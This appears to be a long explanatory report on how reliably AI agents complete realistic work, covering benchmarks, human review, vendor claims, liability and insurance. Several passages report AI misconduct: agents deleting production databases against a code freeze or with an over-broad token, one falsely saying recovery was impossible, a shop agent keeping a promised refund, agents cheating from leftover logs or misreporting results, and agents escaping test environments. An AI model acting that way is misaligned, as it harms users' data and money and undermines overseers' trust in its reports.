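Model judges have more to work with when the standard is explicit. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, had a model write small neural networks that predict how brain tissue, rubber and pig skin respond to being stretched or squeezed. Each network has to obey nine physical constraints. For example, stretching a piece of rubber and letting it return must not create energy. An inspector, which was another instance of the same model, read the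 code and sent it back if it found a violation. Numerical tests then showed which of the approved networks really met the constraints:

| Model | No inspector | Inspector | Inspector that can run the numerical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Without an inspector, about one in ten of Opus's networks broke a physical law, and the inspector seems to have halved that rate. But each rate comes from about 120 networks, so the difference is about six networks and could be due to chance.

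The inspector's rejections raise further doubts about the gain. It sent back roughly 15% of first drafts, and 97% of the networks that the Opus inspector rejected without numerical tests were fine. An inspector that rejects almost only good work can't have filtered out many bad networks. If the gain is real, it may have come from the extra revision after each rejection. Tacke and colleagues consider the false alarms desirable because they err on the side of caution. False alarms are little trouble when the agent can try again, but they would take up a lot of an employee's time if each one had to be investigated by hand.

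Kimi's inspector had the opposite fault. Most of the networks it rejected were faulty, but so were 40% of those it approved. It mainly missed violations of the constraints that Kimi also had the most trouble satisfying when writing the networks, which would be expected if the writer and inspector shared the same weaknesses. Kimi improved most when its inspector could run the numerical tests, although this comparison favors that inspector because the researchers used the same tests to score the results. A model judge may often be most useful for deciding which exact checks to run.

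### Human review

People can judge work that has no tests and no agreed standard, but they read slowly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

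| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes tripled. The number that received written comments rose by roughly two thirds, about in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The agents became more autonomous mainly because their output grew faster than the number of people checking it.

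Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. The automatic reviewers may have worked, or much of the earlier human review may have caught little. It may also be too early to tell. He and colleagues stress that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company also adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limits on its AI spending, so other firms may see different results.

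Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI involvement, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use.

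The remaining reviews are also less independent than they appear. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide the review. This can help reviewers find problems faster, but if the model explaining a change makes the same error as the model that wrote it, a convincing explanation may lead the reviewer to approve faulty code.

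## How agents perform on realistic long work

Experts who read an agent's work closely often reject work that an automatic check would pass. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Within weeks, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, with no human help.

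These results are for the same model, so the difference must come from the work and how people judged it rather than from general ability.

### Epoch's own work

An October round of Epoch's test, with slightly older models, shows how agents fall short of the employee standard. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help.

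Epoch marked the results against lists of what it would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still call this a failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. Only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task.

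That rule is hard to meet for the same reason that long chains of steps are hard to complete. If a task has 15 items on its list and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, with its misses scattered at random, only 46% of its attempts would be fully acceptable. Average scores could therefore rise for a long time before Epoch could hand over many tasks, and then the number it could hand over might grow quickly.

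The missing 35% also seems to contain the harder items. Models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. The experiment ran and produced numbers, so no error message would have revealed the mistake, and someone had to ask why so many answers were missing.

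For a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to communicate much, whereas an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In general, the leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement, which agrees with METR's finding that models were weak at designing evaluations. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

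The overall verdict rests on a small sample of eleven tasks from one research organisation, and a single attempt at each can't show whether a model fails consistently. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, models could fail its test every year even as agents do more and more of the office's work.

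The rules were also stricter than those for a new employee in their first week, who can ask questions and revise a draft after comments. That help is a form of supervision, so an agent that needed it to reach Epoch's standard would be doing complex work correctly but with less autonomy.

Epoch has also tested agents on a complete research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its performance gain, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", so an agent's own report of success would be poor evidence here.

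The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because researchers try many ideas that fail, and a published technique is one that worked. An average human project might not match it either. The result also comes from a single paper, and a different one might have been easier or harder to match.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs from real freelance projects and explains how it works in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An agent does each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

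The *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth $144,000, according to Epoch AI. The average project is worth about $600 and takes at least 25 hours, though a few very long projects may account for much of the total time.

These are the rates as of July 2026, from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, with the approximate number of projects each would represent:

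| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in eight months, doubling about every three months. It can't keep doubling for long, because three more doublings would take it past 100%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 16.1% probably understates what current agents can do.

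A client who gave Fable 5 such projects and didn't check the work would still have been disappointed about five times out of six. Someone who took METR's time horizons as a guide to all work would have expected a much better result.

Missing background information doesn't obviously explain these results. Brand and Burnham reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and concluded that their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as they improve on these benchmarks, but argue that even high scores wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole profession. A freelance architect, for example, has to find out what the client wants before there is a brief to follow.

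Agents may struggle partly because so many of the projects are visual. An agent can run a program and read the error message, but it has to look at a 3D model to tell whether a building looks right. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that models are still weak at this, and Fable 5.1's crowded chart was also a visual failure.

The automation rate is also a strict measure. A video that the client could fix in 20 minutes counts as a failure, just as an empty file would. So the rate measures how often an agent could replace the freelancer outright, but it is a poor guide to how much time an agent could save one.

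### Code that a maintainer would accept

The best evidence on how automatic scores compare with human judgement comes from software, because researchers can apply both to the same code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses real problems from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR asked maintainers of such projects whether they would accept the code.

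METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests into the project. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. METR adjusted the figure for noise in the maintainers' decisions, since they may also reject good work. If an agent scored 60% on the benchmark and half of its passing changes were unacceptable, about 30% of its attempts would produce code the project could use without further changes.

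An earlier METR study, from August 2025, found an even larger gap on 18 open-source tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but reviewers judged none of it ready to merge. Common problems included missing documentation and too few tests.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. The first flaw can make a model's score too low, and the second can make it too high.

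METR doesn't regard its result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human developer would normally get a chance to respond to them. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision. This caveat is reasonable, but it doesn't help a user who wants to leave the agent alone, because someone would still have to review the work and write the comments.

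Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would "actually merge this PR". In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a better question than whether the code is correct, which they now consider the minimum. They published the first version of the benchmark in June.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the method of the next version. The agent receives a copy of a project and one problem to solve, and works alone in a sandbox. Its code must then pass tests the agent can't see and meet a list of requirements written by a maintainer, such as keeping existing features working and following the project's conventions. Writing the list in advance takes a maintainer less time than reading every submission, but the list can't include faults that nobody thought of.

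Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, launched on October 27, 2026, also grades whether a code change meets the maintainers' standard. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison Anthropic published when it announced the model in November. The best agent in that comparison therefore still misses the standard about half the time. METR's figure of about half isn't equivalent, because it counted only code that had already passed the tests.

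The score warrants some caution because Cognition sells a coding agent and Anthropic sells the winning model. Epoch found too little information to assess the quality of version 1.1. The problems are also deliberately hard, so an agent that solves 49% of them may do far better on the routine repairs that take up much of a programmer's time.

### Running a shop for weeks

Running a business requires an agent to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, unlike a freelance project, which ends when the agent hands in its work. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints without human help, and its score is the money it has left at the end.

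Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year of running a business with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Andon roughly estimates that a good strategy would make around $60,000, so the agents could stay in business for the year but were far from running it well.

Some of the profit came from behaviour a shop owner would not want. Opus 4.6, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. This slightly raised its automatic score, although a human judge reading the correspondence would have marked it as a serious failure.

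In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, largely ended the weeks in which the shop sold at a loss. Part of the improvement therefore came from taking decisions away from the agent, just as a refund agent is more reliable when it must follow fixed steps. Staff could still talk the shop's agent into bad deals.

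All these models are several generations old, and current ones would probably earn more. Greater capability might not prevent an agent from keeping a refund, as Opus 4.6 did, because a more capable agent still told to maximise its balance might only find better ways to keep the money.

### Breaking into a simulated network

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could find a way in by itself. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) reports that specialists had reviewed the security of the design and that nobody had planted a weakness.

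EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated fault in the testing infrastructure stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute puts the model's median cost at $168.

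The agent worked alone on a complex task and succeeded every time. This is a counterexample to the view that no agent can be both autonomous and correct on complex tasks.

The test conditions helped the models, though. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Members of the public would face the safeguards in the ordinary version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a real company may have staff who respond to an intrusion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

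Twelve successes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they sound. An agent that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. More importantly, every run used the same network, so the result shows only that the model is consistent on one very hard task. It may consistently fail on another.

Agents have had other successes like the institute's. In MirrorCode, another Epoch benchmark, agents must rebuild a whole computer program without access to its source code. O'Connell (2026) reports in *MirrorCode* that AI can rebuild entire programs from start to finish. Some of the computer-checked proofs that models have written with very little human involvement are also successes of this kind.

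Agents have also become good at Slay the Spire, a long strategy game in which a player builds a deck of cards over many fights and one defeat ends the run. The models had to click the right things on the screen, which they did without help. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

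### Why the results differ so much

The successes share some features that most of the failures lack: the agent can check whether it has succeeded, a failed attempt has no consequences, and the agent needs to know little that it hasn't been told. The table compares the tests on these features. Its middle columns are judgements. The percentages can't be ranked against one another because the tests measure different things.

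| Test | Can the agent check success? | Are failed tries free? | Unstated context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Yes | Yes, with nobody defending | Little | 12 of 12 runs |
| Slay the Spire, basic difficulty | Yes | No, a defeat ends the run | Little | 98% of runs |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Partly | Until the agent submits | A project's conventions | 49.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Rarely | Until the agent submits | Some | 16.1% of projects |
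| Epoch's work, October | Partly | Until the agent submits | A lot | 65% of list items |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Only its bank balance | No, mistakes cost money | Some | About $8,000 |
| New research technique | Yes, by experiment | No, experiments are costly | Little | 15% of the human gain |

Checking results and retrying without penalty are most useful together, because an agent that can recognise success can keep trying until something works. Computer-checked proofs allow both, and so did the network test. An intruder soon finds out whether an attempt has worked, and with nobody defending the network, GPT-6.2 Astra lost only time and computing when an attempt failed. On Epoch's design task, Fable 5.1 could easily have drawn dozens of charts, but it evidently couldn't tell that its chart was too crowded, so more drafts might not have helped.

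The same feature can change with the setting. If a security team had been watching Zero Energy, one clumsy attempt might have alerted them and ended the run. The institute's result is therefore little evidence of how the model would perform against defenders. Repeating the test on the same network with defenders would be very informative because it would change only one feature.

Unstated context is what a person doing the job knows but the instructions leave out. A programmer who has worked on a project for a year knows which shortcuts its maintainers dislike, and an Epoch designer knows how much information fits in one of its charts. Examples and written conventions supply some of this knowledge, but Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples and still missed what they had in common. Some tasks need little of this knowledge. The rules of Slay the Spire are the same for everybody, and an agent trying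 to enter a network doesn't need to know its owner's preferences.

The three features don't explain everything. A defeat in Slay the Spire can't be undone, yet GPT-6 Astra almost always wins at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it wins only 17% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Success is equally easy to check at both levels and the context is the same, so the game is too hard for the model at the highest level.

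In Epoch's research project, the best agents achieved only a small part of the human gain, even though the goal was clear and they could measure how well each new training technique worked. An agent that can measure results still needs good ideas to test. The cost of each experiment also limited the number of tries, which may have mattered as much as a lack of good ideas.

The freelance projects don't fit neatly either, because their instructions are fairly complete. The low score on them may be due more to weak vision than to missing context. The features also overlap, so these tests can't show how much each one matters separately. For example, work that depends on unwritten expectations is usually hard to check. And with only a handful of tests, it's easy to find features that fit the results after the fact.

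A controlled experiment could test whether the agents lack judgement or only lack information about what Epoch wanted. Epoch could give half of the agents its marking list before they start, which would supply much of the unstated context and let them check their work against it. If their scores rose from 65% to nearly 100%, the models already had the skill and lacked only that information. If their charts were still crowded, the problem would be the models' judgement.

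Some of the shop's own jobs are easier to check and retry than others. Moving old order records into a new database is long and intricate, but software can compare the totals before and after, and the agent can practise on a copy until they match. A dispute over a cancelled bulk order may take an employee only an hour, but the answer could depend on what a sales manager promised over the phone, and the agent can't try again if it refunds $5,000 by mistake.

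## What product claims about autonomous agents assert, and how to test them

If a vendor tells the shop that its agent "completes complex work autonomously", the shop doesn't know which work, how often the agent gets it right or how much help it had. To test the claim, the shop has to fill in seven details.

| Detail | What the shop should ask |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Did the agent settle ordinary returns or disputes over cancelled bulk orders? |
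| Who chose them | Did the vendor pick the examples, perhaps after seeing the results? |
| Human help | Did anyone write a plan, answer questions, restart the agent or correct it? |
| Standard of success | Did the agent close the ticket or pay the right amount to the right person? |
| Attempts | Was this the first try or the best of ten? |
| Scaffold | Can the shop buy the software that produced the result? |
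| Harm of a failure | Would a mistake mean a clumsy email or a lost $5,000? |

A vendor can lower task complexity by choosing easy tasks, autonomy by having people help the agent, and correctness by using a loose standard of success, all without changing the advertisement.

The number of attempts is especially easy to leave out. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a vendor with a weak agent can nearly always film a success. Even a first-try success proves little, because an agent with a 5% success rate would manage one 1 time in 20. For work an agent must repeat every day, pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) is a much better measure to ask for.

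### Google's $916 operating system

Google (2026) announced in May that a team of AI agents had built a working operating system "from a single prompt", with "no additional guidance or corrections from a human". The finished system could run the video game Doom. The agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity 2.0, Google's app for coding agents. The team used 93 subagents and made 15,314 calls to the model, which would cost $916.92 at Google's normal prices.

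Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, called the single-prompt claim misleading, because Google discloses further down that the prompting ran to "many thousands of lines". Google's wording is ambiguous, and those lines may be mostly standing instructions for the team's seven types of agent, such as the Worker that writes code and the Auditor that looks for cheating, with a much shorter request added. Either way, people did a lot of the planning in advance. If they tuned the instructions to operating systems, the same team might do much worse on payroll software. Subscribers to Google's $200-a-month plan can try the set-up on something else, but Google warns that a couple of tasks will use up a week's allowance.

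Google doesn't define human help either. Rabanser and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone approved an action, restarted an agent by hand or fixed something during the final run, or how many runs came before it. There were at least some, because the first time the agents finished the system, Google found they had cheated by reading conversations left over from past runs. It then added safeguards and ran the task again. The $916.92 appears to cover only the run that worked. If Google needed ten runs at that price, the model fees alone would be about $9,200.

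Running Doom is also a fairly easy test for an operating system. Google admits that the system lacks sandboxing, hardware acceleration and other modern features, and that veteran developers would write better code. Students often build simple operating systems in computer science courses, so there is plenty of public code to copy. Google raised this concern itself and responded by having agents reproduce AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games. But AlphaZero's design is public too, so reproducing it doesn't rule out copying. Comparing the agents' code with existing operating systems might have helped answer the question, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that Google neither reported such a comparison nor released the prompts, code or logs.

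They credit Google with publishing the cost, which many similar reports leave out. They also think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader objected that this doesn't follow when Google withheld the information needed to check it. The reader is right about autonomy, since nobody outside Google knows how much people helped. But if Google's account of the final run is accurate, it is enough to support the narrower claim that a team of agents kept making progress through 15,000 model calls.

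The available details make the claim more modest. Agents with lengthy standing instructions once built a basic operating system, of the kind students build, for about $917 in model fees, after an unknown number of earlier runs. That is still impressive, and Google reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, couldn't do it. But one success gives almost no information about the success rate. Google also describes the work it wants to delegate to such teams as "challenging (yet well-specified)", which excludes many of the jobs an office would most like to hand over.

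### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

One of this year's best-known scores depended more on the scaffold than on how much reasoning the model did. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that the same model scored 99.9% with one scaffold and 62.7% with another.

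With the foundation's standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The table shows some of the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
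|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the standard scaffold. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

OpenAI explains in a footnote to its announcement that it used its own scaffold, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This is a reasonable defence. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* accepts that any developer can use the same features. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to a buyer who uses them, and 62.7% to a company that connects the model to its own software without them. ARC Prize considers both questions legitimate and will publish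 both kinds of score from now on.

The 99.9% is much more misleading in a comparison. OpenAI's results table puts it in the same row as 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. TNW, which repeated that comparison in its launch coverage, now gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a scaffold Nvidia built. A buyer who used that row to choose between the new model and Opus 5 could easily have picked the wrong one.

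The shop can't learn much about refunds from either score. ARC Prize stresses that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Mistakes in the games also don't cost anyone money. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

OpenAI also claimed more broadly that Astra handles the most demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". This compares Astra with other models but doesn't specify a level of accuracy. In the same announcement, Astra scored 63.9% on OpenAI's internal database migration tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests listed under professional work. Both scores were the highest among the models compared, so "unmatched" was true of those tests, but an agent with such scores would need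 a lot of supervision. Calling an agent the best available helps a buyer choose between agents but doesn't show that any of them can work alone.

Published scores can also change after a launch. TNW cites *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI altered five figures in the announcement, including Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, scaffold and run. If so, a buyer should ignore small differences between models and record the version and settings behind any score that matters.

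### Agents that deleted live databases

Launch announcements rarely cover the harm a failure can do. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a site for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the production database, the live one that the application depended on. According to the software writer Jack Vanlightly, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

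Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. Over the following weekend, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent building a new feature would no longer have access to live data. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit was also working on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and The Stack quotes him as saying that backups let users restore a whole project with one click.

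These changes don't depend on the agent becoming more obedient. The freeze had been only an instruction. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, users could talk to the agent only in places where it could destroy things. Separating the databases removes that ability, however the model behaves. The site's explanation for the false statement about the rollback is mundane: the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. This is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of its work, particularly after something has gone wrong.

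A similar accident the following spring had a worse result. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The backups were also lost. The agent had broken its safety rules by using an access token, a kind of digital key, that carried too many permissions.

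Watching the screen doesn't protect against an accident that takes nine seconds, because the observer would barely have started reading the agent's log. Actions that can do harm this quickly have to be checked before the agent takes them, or the agent must have no way to take them.

Two accidents can't show how often agents delete databases, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. But they do suggest that the size of the loss depends more on having a working backup, which Lemkin had and PocketOS didn't, than on which model is running. A buyer can check permissions and backups in an afternoon, which is far quicker than measuring an agent's error rate.

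### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Regulators may take action against vendors who exaggerate what an agent can do. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Air AI. The FTC alleged that the company advertised its "conversational AI" as able to replace human customer service representatives and told small businesses they would make large sums with it. Some customers lost as much as $250,000. Air AI had also advertised "infinite memory, perfect recall" and an ability to "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

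The FTC and Air AI settled in March 2026. According to the FTC, the company and its owners may no longer sell business opportunities or make false claims about any goods or services. The proposed order sets a judgment of $18 million, but the owners will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. The case offers limited guidance on what vendors may say about agents. Most of the charges concerned promised earnings and refund guarantees, though one covered the performance and nature of the service. Because the company settled, no court decided how well an agent must work before a vendor can advertise it as a replacement for staff. The small payment also shows that cheated customers can't count on a regulator to recover their money.

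A business that uses an agent may be liable for what the agent tells customers. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

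Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. The sum was small, but a support agent can repeat the same mistake to thousands of customers.

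The decision was based on negligence, because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A business that tests its agent thoroughly and corrects known mistakes might therefore have a better defence. But a general warning that AI makes mistakes may not help much. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German court's ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly.

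Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a shop that lets an agent pay refunds unsupervised can't argue in its defence that the agent acted alone. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. Defendants can still use other defences, including evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

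### What insurers will cover

Narayanan named insurance as one way for businesses to use unreliable agents in high-stakes work, and insurers have begun to sell it. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell launched on November 10 for small and medium-sized American businesses. The policy covers the business's own losses and claims by others when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output, among other triggers.

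Cowbell's examples resemble the shop's worries. In one, an agent that pays suppliers misreads which invoices staff have approved. It pays some suppliers twice and others for cancelled orders, and part of the money is lost because one supplier then goes into liquidation. In another, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates and no human review, and the clients sue.

When deciding whether to insure a business, Cowbell considers how well the business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them. Fortune (2025) reports that the business model of AIUC, a start-up, also includes independent audits that try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and insurance priced by how safe the system is. Such a price could be more informative than a vendor's claim, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money.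 But insurers have little past data on agents, so early prices may be poor estimates of the risk.

A shop's existing insurance policy may not cover its agent. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that insurers whose policies didn't mention AI now tend to either cover it explicitly or exclude it completely. It also predicts disputes over fault, in which the customer blames the developer and the developer says the customer set the agent up wrongly. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes cyber insurers trying to decide whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker. The question became pressing after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies.

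Insurance suits rare, large losses much better than frequent, small ones. If a shop's agent gets 50 of every 1,000 refunds wrong and each mistake costs $200, the shop can expect to lose about $10,000 for every 1,000 refunds. No insurer could profitably cover that loss for less than $10,000, so the shop might as well pay for the mistakes itself. Insurance makes more sense for a deleted database, which may never happen but could put the shop out of business.

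### Testing an agent on the shop's own work

The shop could answer most of the seven questions with a trial on past requests. It could pick 300 at random from the last year, without showing them to the vendor. For each request, the agent gets the records as they stood before anyone decided it, and drafts a decision without paying anything. Employees then judge the drafts against the returns policy.

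Mixing in some decisions that staff made, without telling the judges which are which, lets the shop measure its employees' error rate as well as the agent's. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time looks much better if staff are wrong 7% of the time. The recorded staff decisions shouldn't serve as the answer key, because some of them will be wrong.

Suppose the judges find 15 wrong decisions out of 300, or 5%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The judges should also note what kind of request each mistake involved, because mistakes of a single kind are easier to work around. Running 50 of the requests five times each would show whether the agent makes the same mistakes every time.

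A trial on old records can't show how customers will behave when they deal with the agent, such as when people talked Claude into discounts in Anthropic's office shop. The shop testing the agent should therefore follow the first trial with a live one in which the scaffold, not the prompt, limits the size of each refund and the total per day. It should also repeat the first trial whenever the vendor changes the model or the scaffold, because changing the scaffold alone can greatly affect performance, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

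### When is human review worth its cost?

The shop can use the error rate from the trial to decide whether to pay for review. Suppose the agent settles 1,000 requests and gets 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer costs $4 per request and catches 90% of the errors. Reviewing every request would cost the shop $4,000 and reduce the number of errors it pays for from 50 to five.

| Cost of an error | Without review | With review |
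|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1,000 | $4,100 |
| $200 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

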